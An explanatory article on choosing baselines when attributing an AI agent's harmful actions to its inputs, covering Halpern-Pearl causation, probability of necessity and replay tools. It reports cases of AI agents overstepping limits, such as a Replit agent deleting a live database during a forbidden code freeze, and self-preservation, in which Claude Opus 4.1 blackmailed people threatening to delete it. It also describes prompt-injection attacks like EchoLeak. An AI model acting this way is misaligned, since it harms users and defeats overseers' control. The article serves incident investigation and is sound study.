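# Choosing the counterfactual when an AI agent's inputs are blamed for harm

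## What it means to blame an agent's input

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. It can search a database, send an email, run a command on a server or pay out money. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". When an agent does harm, investigators usually want to know which of the texts it read led to the harmful action. They may suspect an email with a planted instruction, an out-of-date policy, or a careless sentence in the operator's setup.

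Deciding whether an input is to blame always requires comparing the text the agent read with some other text it might have read instead. Investigators can choose that other text in several ways, and their choice can determine which text they blame and which person they hold responsible for it.

### What an agent reads

The context is everything the model reads before it acts. It normally opens with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator (the business or developer that runs the agent). The user's messages come next. The context then grows as the agent retrieves documents and receives results from its tools. The agent may also load notes from earlier sessions, which engineers call memory. After an hour of work, the user's words may be a small part of the whole. The parts can also contradict each other. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for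 Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports single requests to the coding agent Claude Code that contained instructions both to document code as appropriate and to add no comments, because the system prompt, stored guidance and user requests conflicted.

An input is one separable part of the context that an investigator could blame. Different people usually write different inputs: the operator writes the system prompt, the customer writes the message, and a retrieved document may come from an employee, a supplier or an attacker. Blaming an input can easily lead to blaming the person who wrote it.

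### Why the same context can lead to different actions

A language model produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software randomly picks one according to those probabilities. Two runs from the same context can therefore diverge at any step. Operators can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

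Even setting the temperature to zero does not make the output repeatable in practice. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the sum, and on a shared server that order depends on how many other requests the machine is handling. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers made the arithmetic independent of server load, all 1,000 answers matched.

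A difference like that is cosmetic in a chatbot, but an agent builds on its own earlier output. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, point out that a small deviation can change what the agent knows, which tools it calls and what state it leaves behind. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models from 2024 and 2025 ten times on each of 19 tasks. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order but varied the arguments, which are the values passed to a tool, such as the amount in a payment tool.

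Harm varies from run to run in the same way. Khurdi (*No Task Fails Every Time*, 2026) re-ran customer-service and IT tasks up to 32 times each on nine models, and no task ended in damage on every run. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did damage in 5 of 32 runs of a task in which it should have stopped and waited for approval. An investigator who saw only one of the other 27 runs would have found nothing wrong. Better models had not removed the problem by early 2026. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026) tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

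### Counterfactuals, baselines and effects

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "if the agent had not read the email, it would not have sent the file". Philosophers have long used counterfactuals to analyse causation. In the best-known theory, which David Lewis published in 1973, the truth of a counterfactual depends on the similarity between possible worlds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* explains. Roughly, the statement about the email is true if, in the worlds most like ours where the agent did not read the email, it did not send the file.

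An investigator can edit an agent's context and run the agent again, rather than only imagine what it would have done with a different input. But "if the agent had not read the email" doesn't specify what goes in the email's place, so the investigator has to choose. The replacement could be a blank, a harmless email, or the same email minus one sentence. The alternative that the investigator compares with the actual input is called the baseline.

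Because agents act partly by chance, the comparison is between rates. The harm rate is the share of re-runs from the same context in which the agent takes the harmful action; for Claude Opus 4.6 on Khurdi's task it was 5/32, or about 0.16. The effect of an input is then a subtraction:

effect = harm rate with the actual input − harm rate with the baseline

Suppose an agent leaks a file in 80 of 100 re-runs with the actual email and in 20 of 100 with the baseline. The effect of the email is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. An effect near zero means that the swap made little difference, and a negative effect means that the actual input held the agent back. (With only a handful of re-runs, chance alone can produce a difference.)

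*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method that keeps the run fixed up to the decision in question, edits only the model's context at that point, and samples repeatedly from the original and the edited context. Re-running the whole task instead gives a result that is harder to interpret, because the later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit.

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) applied the same subtraction to publicly reported incidents, but over whole sessions. In one incident, in July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when the customer had forbidden changes. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident offline as a project whose tests shared the live database, so an agent that ran the tests to check its work wiped the records. In a control copy, the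 tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions, so the effect of the shared database was roughly 0.5.

Wang and colleagues describe each control as lacking only the blamed cause, but each control also replaces that cause with something else. In the Replit case the replacement was a temporary database, and for a planted instruction it was neutral text of the same length. By contrast, *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses a re-run without the item as the reference standard for the item's influence, assuming that removing it leaves the task unchanged. That assumption is easy to meet for a user's passing suggestion, but much harder to meet for a system prompt or a tool result in the middle of an agent's work.

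Three baselines cover most of what investigators do:

- The null baseline: the investigator deletes, blanks or masks the input.
- The typical baseline: the investigator replaces the input with one from ordinary use.
- The minimal-edit baseline: the investigator looks for the smallest edit to the input that prevents the harmful action.

A further one, the required baseline, puts in place whatever a rule or duty called for, and it matters mainly to questions of fault.

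### Contribution, remedy and fault

People who ask what caused an incident may want to know whether an input contributed to the harm, what the operator should now change, or who is at fault. The effect of an input is direct evidence on the first question and weaker evidence on the other two.

Wang and colleagues tested a remedy by attaching a warning to every tool result in the replications that had gone wrong most often, naming the hazard and its consequence. In the Replit case, the warning stated that the tests would drop the live database. Harm fell for all five models, and for one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell to 1 of 40 sessions. A neutral note of equal length left harm at 83% to 98%. The warning is a good answer to the question of what to change, but an investigator who looked only for the input to blame would never have found it, because the original agents did not receive it.

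Canale and Soulis (2026) make a similar distinction in *ReplayRCA*. They built a simulated online retailer whose agents issue refunds and cancel orders, and asked other models to repair failed runs by replacing a single action. To score a repair, they restored the exact state before the chosen step, applied the replacement, and let the same agent continue five times. The score was the agent's success rate minus its success rate when it repeated its original action. They note that an effective repair can coincide with the earliest cause of a failure but need not. For instance, if an agent misreads a policy early on, a check just before payment can still stop the wrong refund.

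Fault depends on what each party had a duty to do, which re-running the agent can't establish. In the Replit incident, the user had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission, and the agent held credentials for the live database. Even if re-runs showed that the shared database had a large effect, we still wouldn't know whether the user, Replit or someone else had failed in their duty. Public reports often assign fault first, and sometimes get it wrong. Wang and colleagues cite a headline saying that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error.

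### A framework for listing possible causes

Before anyone can test a cause, they need a list of suspects. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a way to draw one up. They borrow from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators follow a chain of causes from an organisation's practices down to an individual's error, and they sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three categories:

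- System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training data, the learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular use. They include the way the user defines the task, the tools at hand, and the information that the agent reads.
- Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice an input, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. The label implies nothing about a human-like mind.

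Cognitive errors lie closest to the harm, but on this account they arise from system and contextual factors.

Their main example is a prompt injection, text that an attacker plants so that the model will treat it as an instruction. The injection leads an agent to send a user's private information to a third party. One system factor could be software that does not filter what the agent reads, and the contextual factors could include the web pages that carry the malicious text. Better filtering could address the first, and blocking sites known for such text could address the second.

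The example doesn't specify a cognitive error, but the paper's case study does. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. The scaffolding failed to catch the malicious email or the outgoing data, and the attacker's email was in an inbox Copilot could read. Ezell and colleagues leave open two possible cognitive errors. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden command from a genuine request, or identified the command as malicious and complied anyway.

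They present the framework as a way to generate hypotheses. To test those hypotheses, they want developers to keep complete records of the model's inputs and outputs, along with its version and settings such as temperature, so that investigators can reconstruct the incident. Testing whether the email mattered also requires a baseline, which is whatever Copilot should read in its place, and the framework leaves that choice to the investigator.

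Ezell and colleagues class the system prompt as a system factor because it stays the same across uses. It is also an input, since it is part of the model's context before every action and an investigator can edit it and re-run the agent.

### The refund case

An invented example illustrates the choice of baseline. Its numbers are treated as exact, with no sampling error.

A shop's customer-support agent wrongly refunds $900. Before it acted, the model had read three inputs:

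- the customer's message;
- an order note that the agent had retrieved from the shop's records, containing a false line to the effect that refunds are pre-approved;
- the operator's system prompt, which instructs the agent to resolve complaints "quickly".

Re-run from this same context, the agent makes the wrong refund 60% of the time, a harm rate of 0.60.

In the framework of Ezell and colleagues, the system prompt is a system factor, the message and the note are contextual factors, and the agent's trust in the false line is a cognitive error. All three inputs are possible causes of the harm, but these categories don't rank them. To rank them, the investigator changes one input at a time, keeps the other two fixed, and records the results.

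| Input | Harm rate after deletion | Harm rate after replacement by an ordinary counterpart | Smallest edit that brings the harm rate below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | 0.00 | 0.55 | 25 words |
| Order note | 0.30 | 0.05 | 9 words |
| System prompt | 0.45 | 0.60 (every run uses the same one) | 1 word |

An investigator who uses deletion, the null baseline, subtracts each figure in the first column of results from 0.60. The message has the largest effect, at 0.60, compared with 0.30 for the note and 0.15 for the system prompt, so this investigator blames the customer.

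Under the typical baseline, which uses ordinary counterparts, the same subtraction gives 0.05 for the message, 0.55 for the note and 0.00 for the system prompt. Now the note gets the blame, and the next step is to find out who put the false line in the shop's records.

The last column lists word counts rather than effects. The investigator sets a target harm rate of below 0.10 in advance and finds the fewest words that must change in each input to reach it. The fewer words an input needs changed, the stronger the case for blaming it. The system prompt needs one word changed, the note nine, and the message 25, so this investigator blames the operator's prompt.

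The three investigators studied the same agent and the same refund, and none of them made an arithmetic mistake. Under deletion, the customer's message ranks first and the system prompt last, but the two swap places under the smallest edit.

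## Actual causes, and inputs that would each have been enough

Each investigator in the refund case reasoned that the agent would probably not have paid if one input had been different. Lawyers call the yes-or-no form of this reasoning the but-for test. Under this test, an act is a cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened but for the act. In Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* (2024), the psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg gives the example of a driver who speeds through a red light and injures the plaintiff, who would have crossed the road unhurt but for the speeding. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern calls the but-for test perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases, which are civil claims for injury.

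An actual cause is a cause of one particular event. For example, "this planted instruction made the agent leak this file" is a claim about an actual cause, while "planted instructions make agents leak data" is a general claim.

Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, turned the but-for idea into a theory. One event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Lewis counts an event as a cause if either the effect depends on it directly or a chain of events leads from it to the effect, with each event depending on the one before.

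Lewis wanted his theory to cover all the causes of an event. He noted that people often call one of them "the" cause because it is abnormal, under human control, or bad, but he declined to explain how they choose. An investigator deciding which input to blame has to make this kind of choice. Lewis also developed his theory for a deterministic world, and the invented examples below similarly assume an agent that always acts the same way in the same context.

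### Preemption and overdetermination

The but-for test fails in cases of what philosophers call preemption, where a backup would have produced the same result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two assassins who take aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him, and B holds fire after seeing A pull the trigger. A's action caused the death, but it fails the but-for test because B would have fired if A had not. Lewis's chains of dependence give the right answer because the bullet's flight depends on A's taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet, since B has given up by the time it is in flight.

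Looking for a chain of dependence doesn't help if the backup cause is already on its way. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's throw was just as accurate and his rock was right behind hers, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy hadn't thrown, or if her rock had vanished in mid-air. No chain of dependence therefore connects her throw to the broken glass. Lewis later revised his theory substantially because of doubts about how it handled preemption.

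An outcome is overdetermined when two causes operate together and either would have been enough alone. Suppose an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest just as lightning strikes, and the forest burns down. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had happened, so the but-for test identifies neither as a cause. Lewis set such cases aside because he thought people's judgements about them were too unclear to test a theory against.

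Investigators of AI agents can't easily set aside cases where two inputs would each have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose a company's accounts agent is allowed to pay an invoice once any document records the finance director's approval. It reads an email and a ledger note that each falsely record approval of a fake invoice, and it pays.

| False approval in the email | False approval in the ledger | Does the agent pay? |
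|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes (what happened) |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | No |

If the investigator removes only the false approval in the email, the agent still pays because of the ledger, and if the investigator changes only the ledger, it still pays because of the email. Changing either document alone has an effect of 1.00 − 1.00 = 0, while changing both has an effect of 1.00 − 0.00 = 1.00. Whoever wrote the email and whoever wrote the note could each truthfully say that the agent would have paid anyway.

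Legal scholars avoid this problem with the NESS test, which Hart and Honoré first described and Wright developed. It counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. The email passes because it and the agent's instructions are together enough to produce the payment, while the instructions alone are not. The ledger note passes for the same reason. Halpern likes the test's simplicity but objects that it lacks a clear definition of "sufficient".

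### Structural equations

Most current work on these problems uses structural equations, which describe a situation as a set of variables and rules for computing them. For the invoice, let E be 1 if the email contains the false approval and 0 if it doesn't. Let L be the same for the ledger, and let P be 1 if the agent pays. The payment then follows the equation

P = max(E, L)

so P is 1 if either E or L is 1. The equation works in one direction, like an assignment in a computer program: setting E can change P, but setting P doesn't change E. Whatever led someone to write the email lies outside the model, among background conditions that the modeller takes as given. (Halpern calls a setting of these conditions a "context", which has nothing to do with the context that a language model reads.)

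To work out what would have happened with a different email, the modeller sets E to 0, keeps the other equations unchanged and solves them again. An investigator who edits the email and re-runs the agent does the same thing with the real system.

A causal model can identify only causes that it includes as variables. Halpern points out that a model with no variable for unattended campfires can't show that a campfire caused the forest fire. Similarly, the equation above treats the agent's instructions as fixed, so nobody can use it to blame the operator for letting the agent pay on any recorded approval.

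### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, used structural equations to define an actual cause. They published the definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then simplified it. In the 2015 form, take a model M, background conditions u, and an outcome φ. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

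- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happened.
- AC2(aᵐ): there is an alternative value x′ for X, and a set W of other variables with actual values w, such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ while W stayed at w. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

X can be one variable or several taken together. AC3 keeps irrelevant variables out of X. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, the combination of dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

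AC2 is the main condition. If W is empty, it is the but-for test. If W is not empty, the investigator holds some facts about the actual event fixed while changing the suspected cause, which allows the definition to handle preemption. In Suzy's case, Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle still shatters without it, whichever actual facts we hold fixed.

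The accounts agent can produce the same pattern. Suppose it reads the email first, finds an approval and pays without opening the ledger, which it would have checked if the email had contained no approval. Deleting the approval from the email and re-running the agent doesn't prevent the payment, because the agent then finds the note in the ledger. If the investigator also keeps the ledger closed, as it was in the actual run, the agent doesn't pay. The email is therefore an actual cause, and the ledger note, which the agent never read, is not.

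In the original case, the agent read both documents. The email alone meets AC1 but fails AC2, because with E set to 0 the ledger still contains its false approval and the agent still pays. The ledger note alone fails for the same reason. Together they meet AC2, because the agent doesn't pay when both E and L are 0. They also meet AC3, because neither passes alone. The pair is therefore the actual cause, and Halpern calls each member "part of a cause". He observes that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes under this definition.

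The 2005 version counts each document as a cause in its own right. It lets the investigator give the variables in W values other than their actual ones, so we may suppose that the ledger contained no approval. The payment then depends entirely on the email. This freedom could make almost anything a cause, so the 2005 version adds a condition. With the suspected cause in place, the outcome must still occur no matter which variables in W are given their supposed values and which of the other variables are held at their actual values. The email meets this condition because its false approval is enough for the payment whatever the ledger contains.

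Even with the safeguard, the 2005 version counts some odd things as causes. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, but the assassin has changed his mind and never poisons it. Under the 2005 version, the antidote is a cause of the man's survival because it would have saved him if the coffee had been poisoned. By the same reasoning, a filter against planted instructions could get credit for preventing harm that nobody had attempted. Under the 2015 version, the antidote is only part of a cause, together with the assassin's decision not to use the poison.

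The versions would agree if the agent had required both approvals. The equation would then be P = min(E, L), and each false approval would pass the but-for test. The 2015 version distinguishes this case from the one in which either document is enough, which Halpern counts in its favour. The distinction matters for fixing the problem, because correcting one document prevents the payment only if the agent needs both approvals. Otherwise, someone has to correct both documents.

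Adding variables to the model can also change which inputs count as causes. Suppose we add variables for whether the agent paid on the email alone, on the ledger alone, or on both. In fact it paid on both, so the first two variables are 0. If we hold them at 0 and remove the email's approval, the equations no longer give a payment, so the email becomes a full cause even in the 2015 version, and the ledger note does too by the same reasoning. But if we add only the variable for "paid on the ledger alone", the email is a cause and the ledger note isn't even part of one. Halpern defends this result in his forest-fire version of the example, arguing that the variables in a model reflect what the modeller cares about. But two investigators could then agree on everything the agent did and blame different documents because they chose different variables.

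### Which alternative value?

AC2 requires only that some alternative value x′ would have prevented the outcome. The definition doesn't specify which alternative to try. This problem isn't apparent in the invoice example because E has only two values. With a real email, "E = 0" doesn't specify what the agent reads instead, which could even be a refusal from the finance director.

The definition is very permissive in the refund case. Suppose we treat any harm rate below 0.10 as "no refund". Each of the three inputs then has some alternative that prevents the refund (no message, an ordinary order note, or a system prompt with one word changed), so all three are actual causes. The definition doesn't rank them or give any reason to prefer one investigator's baseline over another's.

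Halpern calls the combination of W, its values and x′ a "witness" to the causal claim. Investigators can state the result more carefully by adding "compared with no message" to "the message was a cause". This specifies x′, the part of the witness that they disagree about.

Even the range of values that a model allows can affect who counts as a cause. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river and kill the fish, when 80 kilograms would have been enough. In the 2015 version, only the first company is a cause, since the fish would have died whatever the second did. In the 2005 version, the second company is also a cause if the first could have dumped, for example, 50 kilograms, but not if the first could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing. It seems strange for one company's causal role to depend on amounts that the other never dumped, and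 Halpern is unsure which answer is right.

*Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2012) restricts the alternatives further by ranking possible situations according to how normal they are. Without some restriction, people can choose the comparison that suits them. Gerstenberg worries that a jury might find one simulated accident convincing even though the lawyers could have built a hundred others with different endings.

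### Degrees of responsibility

On all these definitions, something either is a cause or it isn't. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a measure of degree, using the 2001 definition:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on this one. A variable that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

If the winner of an election with 11 voters gets all 11 votes, no voter could have changed the result alone. Five others would have to switch sides, making the result 6–5, before any one remaining supporter could change it. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the actual result is 6–5, each of the six voters in the majority could have changed it alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0.

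In the invoice case, removing one false approval makes the other decisive, so each document has a degree of 1/2. With five false approvals, each sufficient, the degree falls to 1/5. This could mislead an investigator if one attacker wrote all five, since every extra copy lowers the degree for each document while the attacker's part in the payment stays the same. The investigator can avoid this by treating the attacker's decision to plant the copies as a single variable, which has a degree of 1.

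These figures are not shares of a whole, since in the 6–5 election they add up to six. They also depend on which alternatives we allow, as *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes of Suzy's degree of responsibility for the broken bottle. If we may suppose that Billy's accurate throw somehow misses, nothing else has to change and her degree is 1. Otherwise, Billy has to refrain from throwing, and her degree is 1/2.

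### The funding-email experiments

Real models rarely behave like a max function, but experiments on them do show overdetermination. In 2026, Aditya and Gerson, working in the AI safety research programme MATS, investigated why models take surprising actions. They examined one such action, by the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, in particular detail.

Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment for a company based in Myanmar. A legal review in the company's files showed that its largest client, a government security agency, used its product to monitor ethnic minorities. They told the model to make the pitch as compelling as possible and mentioned that people did not often check the logs. The model could improve the email as told, refuse, or add a warning to the investors. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged which it had done. Aditya and Gerson excluded runs in which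 Kimi K2.5 wrote that it might be in a test, which happened less than 10% of the time.

They measured disclosure to the investors, which many people would not call harmful. Some would say the harm lay in leaving the warning out. The method is the same either way, with a disclosure rate in place of a harm rate.

Kimi K2.5 disclosed the problem in 65% of runs. Aditya and Gerson then changed the files and instructions to see which features mattered:

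| Change | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Replace the surveillance material with mundane content | 0% |
| Remove the ethical content, so that the product monitors vehicles rather than people | 35% |
| Remove the sentence about the automated workflow | 51% |
| State that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Add an assessment that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Move the company from Myanmar to Sweden | 59% |
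| State that disclosure would do the company significant damage | 64% |
| Combine several changes | about 3% |

The legal review has an effect of 0.65 compared with a mundane file, but only 0.30 compared with a version of the review without the ethical content. Both figures are correct. The first comparison shows that the model was responding to something in the review, and the second shows that the ethical content accounts for a large part of the response but not all of it.

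The effect of the email's recipient was even less stable. Aditya and Gerson kept the surveillance material and changed only the addressee. The model disclosed in 88% of emails to the company's board, 65% to new investors, 29% to a reporter and 11% to landlords. Addressing the email to investors therefore raised the disclosure rate by 54 percentage points compared with landlords but lowered it by 23 compared with the board.

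Asking the model for its reasons did not settle the matter, because its answers depended on the question. When asked to justify its edits, it cited investor protection in 100% of the disclosing runs, legal compliance in 97% and ethical concerns in 84%, yet removing the ethical content had a much larger effect than removing the risk to investors. When Aditya and Gerson made it rank its motives, it usually put human rights first, which matched the experiments. *Model Incrimination*, a related paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, explains that investigators have no direct access to the truth about why a model acted, so it relies on agreement between independent experiments.

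### Why single changes miss some causes

Moving the company to Sweden lowered disclosure by only 6 points, from 65% to 59%, which on its own suggests that the country hardly mattered. Aditya and Gerson then repeated the change after removing other reasons to disclose. One of those reasons was a sentence in the legal review noting that the company's investor materials called the client relationship "regional security services" without naming the client. They call this sentence the misrepresentation cue. With the ethical and legal triggers already gone, the disclosure rates were as follows:

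| Country | With the misrepresentation cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 18% | 19% |
| Sweden | 13% | 3% |

Compared with the top-left cell, removing the cue alone barely changes the rate, changing the country alone lowers it by 5 points, and doing both lowers it by 15. This resembles the case of the two false approvals, though the pattern is weaker. Either the cue or the country is often enough to lead the model to disclose, so removing only one of them has little effect.

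This is also why the 2005 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition lets the investigator change other variables before testing the suspected cause. An investigator who changes one input at a time, restoring each before changing the next, never sees a masked cause make a difference.

There is good evidence that the country mattered once the other reasons were gone, and weaker evidence that it mattered more than it had before. Aditya and Gerson report 95% confidence intervals, and they questioned the model after 70 runs in which it had disclosed to investors. If those were all the disclosures in the unaltered setting, that setting had about 108 runs. With 108 runs per condition, the fall from 19% to 3% would be very unlikely to be chance, while the fall from 65% to 59% could easily be. The difference between the two falls is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15.

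Changing one input at a time works well when one input dominates. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a later post on the same kind of investigation, describes an experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. Removing one instruction, which told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%.

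When no single change has much effect, the investigator has to try combinations, and twenty inputs make 190 pairs and more than a million subsets. Halpern proved that even with a complete model, deciding whether a single variable's value is an actual cause is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Investigators therefore need some idea of which inputs might substitute for one another, such as two documents that contain the same claim.

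They can also work in the opposite direction, removing all the suspected inputs and then adding them back one at a time. Andreas and Guenther (2022) propose a theory of causation with a similar emphasis. Roughly, they set aside the information that the effect occurred and ask whether the cause would bring it about, and they argue that this handles overdetermination better than tests of dependence do. In the funding-email experiment, starting from the 3% in the bottom right of the table, restoring the cue raises disclosure by 10 points and restoring Myanmar raises it by 16, so both causes are now visible. But adding inputs one at a time misses causes that work only together. For example, if the accounts agent needs two approvals before it pays, adding either one alone has no effect.

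## Agents that act by chance, and re-running an incident

Unlike the accounts agent in the invoice example, real agents act partly by chance. In the refund case, the agent pays in 60% of runs with the false order note and in 5% of runs with an ordinary one, so the false note made a refund more likely. But the refund under investigation might have happened even with an ordinary note.

### The probability of necessity

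In 1999, the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined a measure for this problem, the probability of necessity (PN). It is the probability that the harm would not have happened without the suspected cause, given that both did happen:

PN = P(no harm if the input had been the baseline | the actual input and the harm both occurred)

An input's effect is an average over all runs, including harmless ones, whereas the probability of necessity (PN) concerns only runs that ended in harm, like the incident.

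Re-runs can't measure PN directly, because no single run takes place with both the actual input and the baseline. However, Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how far the two harm rates narrow it down. Let p be the harm rate with the actual input and p′ the rate with the baseline. If the input is exogenous, meaning that it was set independently of the other causes of the harm, then

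max(0, p − p′)/p ≤ PN ≤ min(p, 1 − p′)/p

To see where the bounds come from, suppose we could repeat 100 runs with the order note deleted and each run's random draws unchanged. Of these runs, 60 end in a refund with the note and 30 without it. At most 30 of the original 60 refunds would have happened anyway, so deleting the note prevents at least half of them and PN is at least 0.50. But the 30 refunds without the note could all come from the 40 runs that originally ended without a refund. In that case, deleting the note prevents all 60 original refunds and PN is 1.

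A condition called monotonicity rules out the second possibility. It requires that the actual input never prevents a harm that would have happened with the baseline. PN then equals its lower bound:

PN = (p − p′)/p

If we assume monotonicity, the refund case gives these values:

| Input | PN against deletion | PN against an ordinary counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | 1.00 | 0.08 |
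| Order note | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| System prompt | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Civil courts commonly ask whether something more likely than not caused the harm, which requires a PN above 0.5. The order note just misses this standard when the baseline is deletion and easily meets it when the baseline is an ordinary note. The customer's message meets the standard when the baseline is deletion but misses it when the baseline is an ordinary message.

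Tian and Pearl report that courts have often required the relative risk, p/p′, to exceed 2. A relative risk above 2 guarantees a PN above 0.5 even without monotonicity. Without monotonicity, an input that fails the test may still have been the probable cause, because the formula gives only the minimum PN. The customer's message, for example, has a PN of anywhere from 0.08 to 0.75 against an ordinary message.

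Monotonicity is a strong assumption for a language model. In some runs, the false line in the order note could make the agent suspicious, so that it refuses a refund it would have issued with an ordinary note. Unless investigators have a reason to rule this out, they should report the range.

Exogeneity is easier to secure, because an investigator who edits a saved context chooses the input and changes nothing else. Still, the harm rates must come from the right cases. In an invented example by Tian and Pearl, 16 per 1,000 patients in a trial die with a drug and 14 per 1,000 die without it, so the formula gives a PN of 0.125. Outside the trial, 2 per 1,000 die among people who chose the drug and 28 per 1,000 among those who avoided it. Together, the two sets of figures imply a PN of 1 for people who chose the drug and died. The trial average was misleading because these people were unlike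 the average patient. Harm rates from a general test of an agent could be misleading for the same reason, so the re-runs should start from the context of the incident.

### How many re-runs are enough

The harm rates in the refund case are exact by assumption, but real investigators estimate theirs from a limited number of runs. If an agent does harm in 18 of 30 runs, the estimated harm rate p̂ is 0.60. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

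(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 18 harmful runs in 30, the interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.75.

PN is harder to estimate precisely because it depends on two estimated rates. Suppose the agent pays in 18 of 30 runs with the actual note and 9 of 30 with the note deleted. The formula gives a PN of 0.50, but a standard 95% interval (calculated from the ratio of the two rates) runs from about 0.07 to 0.73. If the agent pays in 2 of 30 runs with an ordinary note, the estimate is 0.89 and the interval is 0.56 to 0.97. Thirty runs per condition are enough to place PN above 0.5 when the comparison is an ordinary note, but they leave it very uncertain when the comparison is deletion. Even 1,000 runs per condition would leave a range of about 0.44 to 0.55 for deletion if the rates stayed the same.

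### Causal Agent Replay

A long incident contains many decisions, and the investigator has to choose where to start the re-runs. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a tool that looks for the decision that led to the harm. The tool records what the agent had in its context before each step, the action it chose and the result it received. The investigator supplies a rule for scoring outcomes, changes something at one step, and lets the agent continue from there many times. The tool offers five changes, which Shah calls interventions:

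- *do_resample* makes the agent decide again from the same context.
- *do_action* forces a particular action.
- *do_observation* replaces the result that a tool returned.
- *do_context* edits the history that the agent reads.
- *do_policy* replaces the model from that step onwards.

To test an input against a baseline, an investigator would use *do_observation* for the order note, which the agent retrieved with a tool, and *do_context* for the customer's message or the system prompt.

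To find the decision, the tool applies *do_resample* to each step in turn. It keeps the earlier actions as they were, redraws the decision at that step, and lets the agent continue. It then compares the share of harmful outcomes with what actually happened and calculates a confidence interval for the difference.

However, redrawing an early step also redraws every later one. Suppose the agent in the refund case looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the payment and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose also that it always looks up the order in the same way and never reverses its decision.

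| Step redrawn | Harm rate | Fall from the actual outcome (1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Decide to refund | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Issue the payment | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Write the confirmation | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Looking up the order appears to matter as much as the decision to refund, but only because the agent makes that decision again afterwards. Shah therefore uses a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval excluding zero. Here that step is the decision to refund, because it is the last point where deciding again could have prevented the payment.

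The rule identifies only a decision, so the investigator still has to test the inputs behind it. It works only if the agent could have decided differently. If a planted instruction makes an agent pay in every run, redrawing has no effect at any step and the rule selects nothing, even though removing the instruction might have prevented the payment. With few re-runs, the interval for the true decision may include zero, and the rule may then select an earlier step.

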